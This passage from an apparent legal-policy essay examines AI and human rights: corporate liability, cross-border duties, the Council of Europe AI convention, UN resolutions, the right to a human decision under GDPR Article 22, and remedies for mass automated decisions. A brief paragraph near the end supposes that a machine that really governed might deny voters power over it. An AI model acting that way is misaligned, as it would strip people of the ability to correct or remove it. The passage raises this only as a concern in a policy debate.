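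None of this binds companies directly. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts in General Comment No. 31 that the obligations in the civil and political covenant do not, as a matter of international law, operate directly between private parties. In 2003 a UN expert body approved draft norms that would have put human rights duties on companies, but a year later the intergovernmental body above it, the UN Commission on Human Rights, declared that the draft had no legal standing. Ruggie built the Guiding Principles to avoid the same fate, and they expressly create no new obligations in international law. States have been negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights since 2014, and Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, was still urging them on in November 2025 (UN News, 2025).

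The case for binding companies directly to human rights duties rests on their power. Venturini and Meira (2026) point out in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* that large technology firms have more money and more lawyers than some of the governments meant to control them. The best argument against binding them is that human rights duties include judgements a company should not make. A state may limit privacy to catch fraud if the limit is necessary and proportionate, and voters and courts can challenge its judgement. Few people would want a software firm to do that balancing for a whole population. Weak governments might also treat the companies' duties as a replacement for their own. These are good reasons not to give companies the same duties as states, but they don't count against a narrower rule that companies must not harm people and must pay when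 they do, which national laws can already impose.

Under a 2017 French law, large companies must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious abuses by their subsidiaries and suppliers, and can owe damages if they don't. UN human rights chief Volker Türk mentioned courts in Brazil, Britain, the United States, Thailand and Colombia that have recently held that companies can be held responsible for abuses linked to their operations or supply chains. The EU adopted a broader due diligence directive in 2024, but narrowed it to very large firms and delayed its start before any company had to comply. The directive also covers what happens upstream of a company but, downstream, little beyond distribution, transport and storage, so a software seller's duty would not cover what a city does to claimants with a program it has bought.

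### When software counts as a defective product

In the EU, the strongest new duty on software companies comes from consumer law. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers argued for decades about whether software was a "product" under its 1985 predecessor. The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

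Liability under the directive is strict, so the victim does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. With an opaque program even this could be hopeless, so the directive contains two kinds of help:

- If she presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
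- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut this.

Judges must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that probably did not exist when the product was first sold, but it cannot use this defence if the defect comes from its own updates, a failure to supply security updates, or other software within its control. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU is liable alongside it.

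But a manufacturer can still use unpredictability as a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Companies will surely raise this defence for learning systems. The reply should be that the test concerns what anyone could have discovered, so a supplier that never checked how its program treats people who have just moved house cannot claim that the flaw was undiscoverable. Member states may also remove the defence for some products.

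The larger limitation is that the directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for their work. It excludes purely financial loss, and its preamble states that discrimination or a breach of privacy does not by itself create liability. The directive therefore does a great deal for a patient whom a diagnostic program misjudges, but nothing for the woman who lost her rent money unless the episode made her ill. Most of the decisions that worry human rights lawyers, about benefits, loans, jobs and visas, cause losses that the directive excludes.

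In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which can include claims for discrimination. It would have let judges order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Once a victim had proved that a company had broken a relevant duty of care, judges would in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims now depend on each country's fault rules. Older EU equality law shifts the burden of proof once a claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, but someone rejected by an algorithm may struggle to find even those facts.

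### One patient, three countries

Human rights are universal, but nearly all the duties above fall on a particular state or depend on its law. A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. A man in Kenya goes to a private clinic with a cough. The clinic sends his chest X-ray to a program that an American company trained and an Irish company runs as an online service. The program classifies his lungs as healthy, but he has tuberculosis, and by the time another hospital finds it he has lost part of a lung.

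He has the same right to health as he would if he lived in Dublin, but where he lives affects who owes him duties under that right and whether he can get them fulfilled.

Kenya owes him the most because he is on its territory, it has joined both covenants, and it has to regulate clinics and the tools they use. He can sue the clinic in a Kenyan court, but getting money from the foreign firms is harder if they have no office or property in the country. Venturini and Meira argue that technology companies rely on this lack of a local presence, and that the same system can face rigorous scrutiny in one country and almost none in another.

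Ireland's duty to the patient in Kenya is contested. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers people within a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The UN Human Rights Committee extends that to anyone within the state's power or effective control, even abroad, but the patient is not in Ireland's power in any ordinary sense. In a 2018 comment on the right to life, the Committee added that states must regulate activities on their territory that have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people elsewhere. In 2017, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights had taken a similar view on regulating companies. If the committees are right, Ireland owes the patient some care in how it regulates the company, but not all governments accept that their treaty duties extend this far.

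The United States owes him the least because it never ratified the economic and social covenant, and it has long maintained that the civil and political covenant protects only people who are both on its territory and under its jurisdiction.

He might do better as a private claimant. Under EU rules he can sue the Irish company in Ireland, wherever he lives. For defective products, however, the court would usually have to apply the law of the country where the victim lives, if the product was sold there. Here that is Kenyan law, so he probably could not use the new directive's strict liability and presumptions, though a patient in Dublin who received the same wrong answer from the same server could. In the United States, a judge can decline a case that seems to belong in another country's courts. But in 2019 England's highest court let more than 1,800 Zambian villagers sue the mining company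 Vedanta in England over pollution from its Zambian subsidiary, partly because they might not have obtained justice at home.

So the man's right is still universal, but the duty to fulfil it largely isn't. Kenya could fix part of this alone by letting foreign diagnostic services operate only if they appoint an insured local representative who can be sued, much as the EU makes importers liable. But it may lack the bargaining power to do so, since, as Venturini and Meira observe, many governments in the Global South negotiate with these companies from a much weaker position. Fixing the rest depends on the countries where the companies are based, and requires agreement between states.

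### What states have agreed

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only agreement on AI and human rights meant to bind states generally. The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that public authorities, and private firms acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

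As a compromise, each party must address the risks from all other private companies, but can choose between applying the convention's principles and obligations to them and taking "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway has chosen to apply the obligations and Ukraine prefers other measures. The EU applies them through its AI Act, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) makes that act and other existing EU law the only means of carrying out the convention. The EU has therefore promised little beyond its existing law, and it has postponed some of the act's duties, including those for high-risk systems. The convention does not cover activities that protect national security.

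The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe (Wahl 2025, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. In late October the Dutch government's table showed 21 signatories, no other ratification and no date of entry into force. The treaty takes effect at least three months after the last ratification it needs, so it could not have been in force by December. *AI and the global rights mandate* (Kakoti) reports that the convention had reached 15 ratifications by late 2025, but it had none then. The figure may refer to signatures.

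The convention's missing ratifications may take a while. The EU has decided that only the Union should join, not its 27 member states. All 27 belong to the Council of Europe, so the three ratifications needed from Council members have to come from the other 19. Fifteen of those have signed, including Britain, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine. Kenya has not signed, and the United States has signed but not ratified, so even if the convention were in force, it would do little for the man with tuberculosis.

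States have agreed on more at the United Nations, but with fewer binding commitments. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, without a vote. The United States led it and more than 120 states co-sponsored it, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024). In the resolution, states called on one another not to use, or to stop using, AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law.

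On 6 October 2026, the Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first devoted entirely to AI and human rights. Velez (2026), in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, notes that Bangladesh and other states from the Global South led the effort. Thirteen states from four regions sponsored the resolution, and no state requested a vote. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, Shany lists the rights that states acknowledged to be at risk, including non-discrimination, privacy, free expression and decent labour standards. The states agreed that international law applies to AI from design to use, and endorsed human rights due diligence, meaningful human oversight and access to effective remedies. According to Swissinfo's *UN Human Rights Council in Geneva calls for safeguards on AI*, the states also called for clearly defined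 responsibilities and a ban on any application that fails to respect human rights. The High Commissioner's office is to report within a year.

Shany, who argued in 2025 for an international AI bill of human rights, welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways, and his summary of it supports that view. The operative paragraphs ask states to "consider" the effects of AI on human rights when they regulate, to take appropriate measures, and to allow for different national contexts and capacities. A government could do all of this without changing anything. Due diligence, oversight and remedies appear in the preamble, where states usually put what they will affirm but not commit to. Council resolutions are not legally binding in any case.

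ISHR's *HRC63* (2026) collects the reactions of civil society groups. They welcomed the text's attention to economic and social rights and to environmental harm, but wanted stronger language on historically marginalized people and regretted how little it contains on AI surveillance and freedom of assembly. Together with the convention's exemption for national security, these gaps form a worrying pattern. States have agreed least about the systems they use to watch people, although a state's human rights duties are clearest for its own conduct.

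Governments still disagree on the basis for regulation, despite the broad language. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the EU, Australia and Uruguay spoke of grounding AI in human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). In November a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, to adopt a Russian draft with a clause that AI must respect human rights throughout its life. Western governments objected mostly to the parts on sharing technology, CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports. North Korea was among the draft's co-authors, so a claimant can learn very little from the human rights clause alone.

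Türk tried to turn such language into specific duties in an open letter of 14 September 2026. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) quotes him as calling self-regulation by the companies that build the most advanced AI "nowhere near sufficient". Two days before the letter, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for the industry to slow down so that safeguards could keep up, and leaders of rival firms had agreed. Türk welcomed this but wanted governments to act too. He asked the countries where these companies are based to require reports of serious incidents, verify what the systems can do, and make human rights due diligence compulsory. dpa-AFX's *UN Rights Chief Calls For Tighter AI Rules To Avoid 'existential Risks'* reports that he wrote that those few states "have a particular obligation" to hold the companies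 accountable. He also asked companies to share what they learn from safety failures and accept independent monitoring inside the firm, according to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*.

The "particular obligation" is the most interesting part because it is what the Kenyan patient lacks. It goes somewhat beyond what many governments accept as present law, but it seems right about who can prevent harm. The United States and China, where most of these firms are based, can inspect a company before its product reaches anyone, and Kenya can't. Compulsory due diligence would also turn the Guiding Principles from a standard into law where that matters most. But a letter from the High Commissioner isn't binding, and the countries he most needs to persuade are competing with each other.

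Other proposals are at an earlier stage. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which his government will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Its themes are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

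The G20 is a sensible place to seek international agreement, since it includes both the United States and China. Disclosure and independent checks would help prevent harm and give investigators evidence to work from. The announced themes include neither a remedy for the people harmed nor a rule about which country's courts should hear their claims. Governments find human oversight the easiest theme to endorse, but the evidence on reviewers suggests that it achieves little unless somebody also pays for their time. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. Until such a law exists, a British claimant has to rely on the general law of negligence, data protection and discrimination, and on whatever a court will require a public body to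 explain.

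## Whether people have a right to a human decision when a machine decides better

The woman who lost her housing benefit may not care which institution owes her which duty. She may just want a person to decide her case. Many governments now endorse some version of a right to a human decision, meaning people's right to have a person decide or review matters that seriously affect them. This right is easy to defend when the machine is bad at its job, but much harder when it makes fewer mistakes than the people who would replace it.

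### Three versions of the right

*The right to human decision*, a paper for a 2026 machine learning conference, describes three forms that the right can take:

- Review: a machine decides, and anyone who objects can take the result to a person who has the final say.
- Opting out: anyone can refuse to have a machine decide and get a decision from a person instead.
- Barring machines: the law reserves certain decisions for people, even if the person affected would prefer a machine.

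Human review is usually the cheapest option, because officials see only the cases that people contest. Opting out takes more staff, since somebody has to decide each of those cases from scratch. Both leave the choice to the person affected. Under a ban on machine decisions, a defendant who expected a program to treat him more fairly than the local judge could not ask for the program.

The African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed some version of a right to a human decision, according to the paper. Some of this support is weak. The American endorsement came in the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Shany describes as now abandoned.

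It is also unclear what makes a decision human, because people choose a program's data, aims and thresholds, so every result involves some human judgement. Huq (2020) concludes in *A Right to a Human Decision* that the dispute is about timing, because supporters of the right want human judgement after a program has reached a result about a particular person. For the woman, that means someone who looks at her file, in addition to the engineers who designed the system for files in general.

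### From a French law to Article 22

Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), traces the idea of a right to a human decision to a French data protection law of 1978. The law barred judges from basing an assessment of someone's conduct even partly on an automated profile of their personality, but it let officials and companies use such a profile as long as it was not the only basis for their decision.

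The EU adopted a version of this right in a 1995 directive and then in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Article 22's ban has three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

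The word "solely" is a weak point because a bank could pay a clerk to approve every refusal and then say that a person had decided. European data protection regulators have said that token human involvement does not count, but even a sincere reviewer can miss a machine's errors.

Other countries have copied or adapted the idea. Under a 2021 Chinese law, people can demand an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them and reject it if only a machine made it. The African Union's data protection convention, in force since June 2023, contains a version of the right. The Council of Europe's updated data protection convention is milder, since its version covers a fully automated decision only if nobody has taken the person's views into account.

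### The SCHUFA ruling

The most important ruling on Article 22 concerns SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a customer a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. The customer asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

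In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was poor. The judges were concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank would have to explain it without knowing how the score was produced, while SCHUFA, which did know, would not have to explain anything to the customer.

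The court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected. This matters because people often do not know that a program has made a decision about them. The judges left it to the German court to decide whether a national statute provided a valid exception.

The ruling makes it harder to pass off a machine's decision as a human one by having a person sign it. If the city's caseworkers stop payments almost every time the fraud system flags someone, the same reasoning suggests that the flag is the decision. But much depends on how heavily caseworkers rely on the flag, which a claimant can hardly find out alone.

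### Proposals to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments it presented as simplification. The package would have replaced Article 22's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

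The Commission also wanted to loosen the exception for contracts, so that automation could count as necessary even if a person could have made the decision. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works on policy for EDRi, warned in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that companies could then justify automation simply because their business model depended on it.

Member states resisted some of this. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported in March 2026 that their first compromise had dropped the changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note on a second compromise, keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions. But it also keeps a softer version of the contract change in a recital, a passage that guides courts without binding them. Under that recital, a lender would not have to show that only a machine could have made the decision.

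*EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* in The Paypers reports that EU member states approved their negotiating position on changes to the GDPR on 21 October 2026. *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* in The Brussels Times lists changes on matters such as research, sensitive data and cookies, but none to Article 22. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its position, so the original wording still applied.

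If the April recital survives, it will mostly affect loans, insurance and other private contracts, because governments that automate benefits usually rely on a law rather than a contract. Customers would keep the right to have a person intervene, so in practice the EU would be moving from barring automated decisions towards reviewing them.

### The argument from better decisions

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds the whole trend puzzling. She points to significant evidence that automation works in health care, transport, public administration and other high-stakes fields, yet lawmakers insist on a human more firmly as the stakes rise. The argument against the right to a human decision can be set out as follows:

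1. Many rights are rights to an outcome, such as the benefit that the law promises.
2. A person who gets a wrong decision loses that outcome, whether a human or a machine made the mistake.
3. For some kinds of decision, a machine makes fewer mistakes than the people available.
4. A right to a human decision would put people back in charge of some of those decisions.
5. The right would therefore leave more people without what they are entitled to.

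Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which used a machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and went back to human judgement, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate, so some residents presumably kept bad pipes for longer. Delay can further strengthen the case against a right to a human decision. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, cites backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, where insisting on a judge may mean waiting years for any decision.

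Huq also describes a case that seems to count against the argument. An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. The case is consistent with the argument, which allows machines to make mistakes as long as people make more. But it exposes a weakness in the fourth premise, because a person can review a machine's decision without replacing it. A reviewer who overturned only wrong decisions would make the system more accurate. Real reviewers miss errors and sometimes overturn correct decisions, so an agency would have to measure whether review helps.

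The first premise also leaves out rights to a procedure, so someone could accept every step of the argument and still think people have a right to a human decision for some reason other than accuracy.

### Huq's four justifications

Huq looks for such a reason and considers four candidates.

The first possible justification for the right is that people decide more accurately than machines. He thinks this would be enough to justify the right, but that it is true only in some settings and may not stay true. Machine-learning tools often make fewer errors overall than people do. Both can be biased, but engineers can in principle correct a program's bias mathematically, which they can't do with a judge's. He also argues that reviewing individual results brings a short-term gain, which should not be confused with the larger long-term gain from improving the machine.

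Another possible basis for the right is the affected person's interest in taking part in the decision and hearing the reasons for it. Huq replies that appearing before an official can be humiliating, especially when the official is in a hurry or dislikes the claimant, and that an impersonal machine may protect dignity better. Officials also already make many serious decisions without giving reasons. American police stop people in the street without a written justification, and the Supreme Court usually gives no reason when it refuses to hear a case.

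A related objection is that the machine's method is flawed because it does not reason and treats people as members of a category. Huq answers that people did the reasoning earlier, when they chose what the program would look for, and that settling it in advance guards against arbitrary treatment. Human officials also often rely on categories.

Finally, machine decisions might harm people other than the one being judged. For example, officials who no longer decide cases might lose the skill to notice when the system goes wrong. Huq finds that such harms don't provide a general justification for a right to a human decision either. An individual right also seems a poor remedy, since one claimant's request for a human decision does little to keep officials in practice.

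Huq concludes that people should have a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that takes account of due process, privacy and equality. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls this a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), he adds that many people already prefer to deal with machines. eBay settles some disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and customers who have used this service are more likely to come back than those who never had a dispute. He expects that people may one day claim a right to a machine's decision.

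Several of Huq's replies show only that officials often fail to give people what supporters of the right want. If rushed officials humiliate claimants, a government could buy a machine, but it could also hire more officials. Huq also rejects only a general right to a human decision, not every particular one. He accepts that machines may be unsuitable for fundamental choices about values. He also allows that the case for a human decision is stronger when the official would have evidence about the individual and the machine would have only statistics, though he doubts that this applies widely. It applies to the woman who left her husband, because a caseworker could have asked her why she moved.

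### Doctors and a diagnostic system

The strength of the third premise depends on the task and on how it is tested. Suppose a diagnostic system and a group of generalist physicians work through the same simulated emergency cases, asking questions and ordering tests. The system diagnoses 80 per cent of the cases correctly and the physicians 50 per cent (both figures are invented).

If that result held for real patients, a hospital that insisted on unaided physicians would misdiagnose 30 more patients in every hundred. That would be hard to reconcile with a right to the highest attainable standard of health.

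Simulated cases test diagnostic reasoning well because the system and the physician can draw on the same facts. Both have to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when they have enough information. Typical emergency cases are also more informative than the puzzles in medical journals because they are closer to ordinary practice.

But in a simulation, somebody has already described the patient. Nobody has to notice that a man is struggling to breathe, or that a woman will not say how she got her bruises while her husband is in the room. The physicians cannot examine anyone, and a system that beats generalists might not beat specialists. These cases also have a diagnosis to find, so they show less about how a system would handle the many patients who have nothing seriously wrong. Even after a correct diagnosis, recovery depends on treatment and on whether the patient trusts the advice.

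Even a perfect trial on real patients would not justify forcing a machine's diagnosis on anyone. Competent adults can already refuse medical advice, good or bad, and usually bear most of the harm themselves. An opt-out is easy to defend in such cases, but harder when the risk falls on someone else. A parent under investigation might prefer a human social worker to a more accurate program, but a mistake would harm the child.

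The averages also do not reveal whether the system's mistakes fall mainly on certain patients.

### A hundred thousand cases

In an invented example, an agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a year, 10,000 of them from members of a minority. Its officials get 8 per cent of claims wrong, both for the minority and for everyone else. A new machine gets only 3 per cent wrong overall, but 20 per cent of the minority's claims.

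| Wrong decisions | People decide every case | The machine decides every case | People decide the minority's cases, the machine the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (90,000 claims) | 7,200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Minority (10,000 claims) | 800 | 2,000 | 800 |
| Total | 8,000 | 3,000 | 1,800 |

The machine makes 5,000 fewer mistakes overall. It makes 6,200 fewer about people in the majority but 1,200 more about people in the minority, whose error rate is now about 18 times the majority's.

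Human rights law does not let a state choose the machine just because it makes fewer mistakes in total. If the minority is an ethnic group, the state has an immediate duty not to discriminate against its members, so it would have to justify the machine's extra mistakes about them. It could hardly show that those mistakes were necessary, because the arrangement in the last column produces fewer mistakes in total and no more for the minority than before.

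But rights do not obviously require going back to officials for everyone either. The 6,200 people in the majority whom the machine would have spared also have a right to social security, and a state would need a reason to knowingly give up a way of protecting them.

Suppose those were the only two choices. Some moral philosophers, notably T. M. Scanlon, compare individual complaints one by one without adding them up. A member of the minority could complain that the machine raises her risk of a wrong decision by 12 percentage points. A member of the majority could complain that using officials raises his by about 7. Her complaint is stronger, so on this approach the agency should keep its officials. Many people will feel that 6,200 wrong decisions should count for more than this approach allows, and human rights treaties do not settle the question.

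Agencies usually have more than two choices. The mixed arrangement is the best in the table, but it requires the agency to sort claimants by group, which is offensive if the groups are ethnic, even when the purpose is to help. Sorting is easier to defend if the minority consists of people with unusual circumstances, such as those who have recently moved. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes letting individuals contest a general rule that does not suit their case, while keeping the rule for everyone else.

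Another way to avoid official sorting is to let anyone opt out of the machine's decision. If half the minority and nobody else chose to have officials decide, total mistakes would fall to 2,400. If a fifth of the majority did so too, the total would rise to 3,640, which is more than the machine alone would make but far fewer than officials alone would make. Unless the agency published error rates for different groups, people would also be poorly informed when they chose, and those who most need to opt out would have no reason to.

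Huq would reply that the agency should fix the machine, and that his standard already includes equality, so he would not call this one well calibrated. Cox, discussed below, illustrates the trade-off with self-driving cars that cope badly with kangaroos. Such cars may still be safer overall where kangaroos are rare, but the trade-off looks different to someone who lives among them. Engineers may need months to collect better data, and until they succeed, a right to a human decision protects the 10,000.

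### Dignity and reasons

So far the case for a human decision has rested on machines' mistakes, so it would weaken as machines improved for everyone. Shany and Tasioulas look for grounds that might still hold even then.

In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Shany (2023) argues that this right is on its way to becoming a new human right. He finds that lawmakers have justified new human rights in the past by making moral claims, analysing a problem that existing rights do not solve, and pointing to broad political support. Lawmakers already make moral claims for a human decision, citing arbitrariness, discrimination and human dignity, and they point to how fast AI is spreading. They rarely claim worldwide political support, but Shany thinks the growing number of laws and treaties will allow them to.

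This method is mostly descriptive, as Shany acknowledges. It can predict that states will recognise the right without showing that they should. He makes the moral case in later work, where he says that machines cannot feel empathy or regard someone as a full human being, so being under their authority may itself offend dignity. Huq's reply has some force here, because an overworked official may not regard anyone as a full human being either. But the official is capable of it, and a claimant can appeal to that capacity. It seems people could reasonably decide for themselves whether this is worth a higher risk of error, which favours a right to opt out of machine decisions over a ban on them.

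Shany notes that many human rights advocates resist new rights because they fear devaluing existing ones. He suggested in 2023 that the UN Human Rights Council could formally recognise a right to a human decision. In its October 2026 resolution on AI, the Council endorsed meaningful human oversight, which is a duty on institutions, not a right that individuals can claim.

Tasioulas focuses on judges. He understands the rule of law as a set of formal demands on a legal system, such as that laws be public, clear, stable and possible to obey, and that officials act in line with them. This last demand, which he calls congruence, seems to favour machines, because judges get tired, take bribes, and may sentence more harshly after their football team loses. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has argued that a machine could replace judges if expert lawyers found its judgments at least as persuasive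 as those of humans, because the result matters and the process does not.

Against this, Tasioulas separates conforming to the law from complying with it. A decision conforms if it matches what the law requires, while a judge complies by using the law as a guide in reaching the decision. A computer program that decides benefit claims could refuse exactly those the law requires it to refuse by relying on a pattern, such as fraudsters happening to change address and bank account in the same week. Its decisions would conform to the law, but no legal rule would have guided them.

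Tasioulas thinks the debate has neglected process, including whether a decider can explain a decision and answer for it. He opens with a passage from Plato in which doctors who treat slaves prescribe without explanation, while doctors who treat free people discuss the illness with them and seek their consent. Both might prescribe the same medicine, but the patient who gets an explanation can correct a mistaken assumption and knows what to do differently. Tasioulas doesn't rule out replacing judges with machines, but he thinks much of the value of this process could be lost.

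A doctor could use a program's diagnosis and still explain it to the patient and listen to objections. The patient's need for an explanation and a chance to object is therefore a stronger reason to have someone who understands the decision and can change it than to have a person decide first.

### Uncertainty about values

In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) thinks that both camps have overlooked what she calls normative uncertainty, where even someone who knows all the facts may be unsure what ought to be done. She argues that this weakens the best argument on each side.

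Supporters of human decisions often say that people, unlike opaque machines, can explain themselves. Cox says they want an aligned explanation, in which the reasons that justify a decision are also the ones that produced it. She imagines a judge evenly torn between two theories of how judges should decide. Each theory treats the case as easy, but they give opposite answers, so he flips a coin. An opinion that admitted this would be wrong according to both theories, so he gives the reasons that one theory supplies, which are not why he ruled as he did. Real judges use subtler methods than coins, but Cox argues that they often have the same motive to leave their uncertainty out of their opinions.

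This shows that human explanations may not give the real reasons for decisions in hard legal cases, which are Cox's main concern. It is weaker evidence about routine welfare decisions, where a caseworker who stops a payment because a claimant's income is over the limit can normally state her real reason.

Cox then turns to the better-decision argument, which assumes that people know what "better" means. The usual answer is that engineers should pick the most plausible theory and build it in. She gives two kinds of case where this is irrational.

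In one example, the designers are 51 per cent confident in a theory under which either ruling is acceptable and 49 per cent confident in a theory under which only a ruling for the plaintiff is acceptable. A ruling for the plaintiff is acceptable under both theories, but a machine that follows only the favoured theory might rule for the defendant.

In the other, the designers are 90 per cent confident in a theory on which ruling for the plaintiff would be a minor mistake. They give 10 per cent to a theory on which ruling for the defendant would be a huge one. If a minor mistake counts as 1 and a huge one as 100 (the numbers are only illustrative), the expected cost of each ruling is:

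- for the plaintiff: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- for the defendant: 0.1 × 100 = 10

A machine built on the favoured theory still rules for the defendant. Cox warns that the sum is not a general solution, because rival theories may not measure mistakes on the same scale. She admits that nobody has solved this problem.

Cox's argument doesn't prove that humans should decide. An official can be as dogmatic as any program, and engineers are working on systems that represent uncertainty about their own aims. Cox thinks that a well-calibrated machine would often be uncertain, so people would still have a role in its decisions. She thinks the important question is how many cases to settle at once. A self-driving car has no time to deliberate, so a rule fixed in advance makes sense. Hard cases may be the reason to have a court, and it may be better to decide them one at a time.

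This suggests a different answer for each version of the right. Barring machines seems justified mainly where the decision is largely a choice between values and the person judged should not be the only one to choose. Opting out suits decisions where any harm falls mostly on the person who opts out, provided that they can learn the odds. The case for review is the broadest, because review can catch an exception such as the woman's while keeping the machine's accuracy for everyone else. It depends on reviewers having the time and independence to find mistakes.

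### Handing decisions to AI

The same disagreement arises on a much larger scale over whether people should ever let AI systems that surpass them decide how a society is run.

The argument for handing decisions to machines is that they should make every decision they make better than people do, without limit. If a system diagnoses, drives and judges claims better than people, each refusal to use it leaves somebody worse off, and there is no obvious point at which to stop handing decisions over. The argument for keeping humans in charge is strongest when the decision is about what a society should aim for. Measuring accuracy can show which driver crashes less, but not how much a society should spend on pensions. Voters who dislike a minister's decision on pensions can remove the minister. They would need some equivalent power over a machine, and a machine that really governed might be able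 to deny them that power.

Many decisions about rights involve both tasks and governing, which makes it hard for a government to give machines only the tasks. Working out how much housing benefit a family is due is a task, but deciding that a change of address is enough to stop payments until the claimant proves her innocence is an exercise of public power, even if it is only a setting in a fraud program. A ministry that automates one such task after another could hand over a good deal of governing to machines without anyone having voted for it.

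## Whether a person can obtain a remedy against mass automated decisions

A ministry can automate its fraud checks without asking voters, but it still owes the people it wrongs an effective remedy. For the woman whose housing benefit stopped after she left her husband, that comes down to five things, and a fast or busy system can spoil each of them:

- She has to know that somebody made a decision about her. If a program only raises her risk score, nobody may write to her at all.
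- She has to understand the decision well enough to see the mistake. An office that sends thousands of letters a week tends to state the result and leave out the reasons.
- She must be able to contest it before someone who can change it and has time to read her file.
- She needs the decision suspended in the meantime. Software can stop her rent money overnight, whereas an appeal may take months.
- She needs compensation for what she lost. When 400,000 people each lose a few hundred dollars, hardly any of them will find it worth paying a lawyer.

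Australia and the Netherlands have both run systems that failed people at most of these points, and both governments have since tried to repair the damage.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and at its height issued some 20,000 welfare debt notices a week. The Federal Court of Australia explained the method in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The amount of a benefit depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual figures. The welfare department spread each person's annual earnings evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported.

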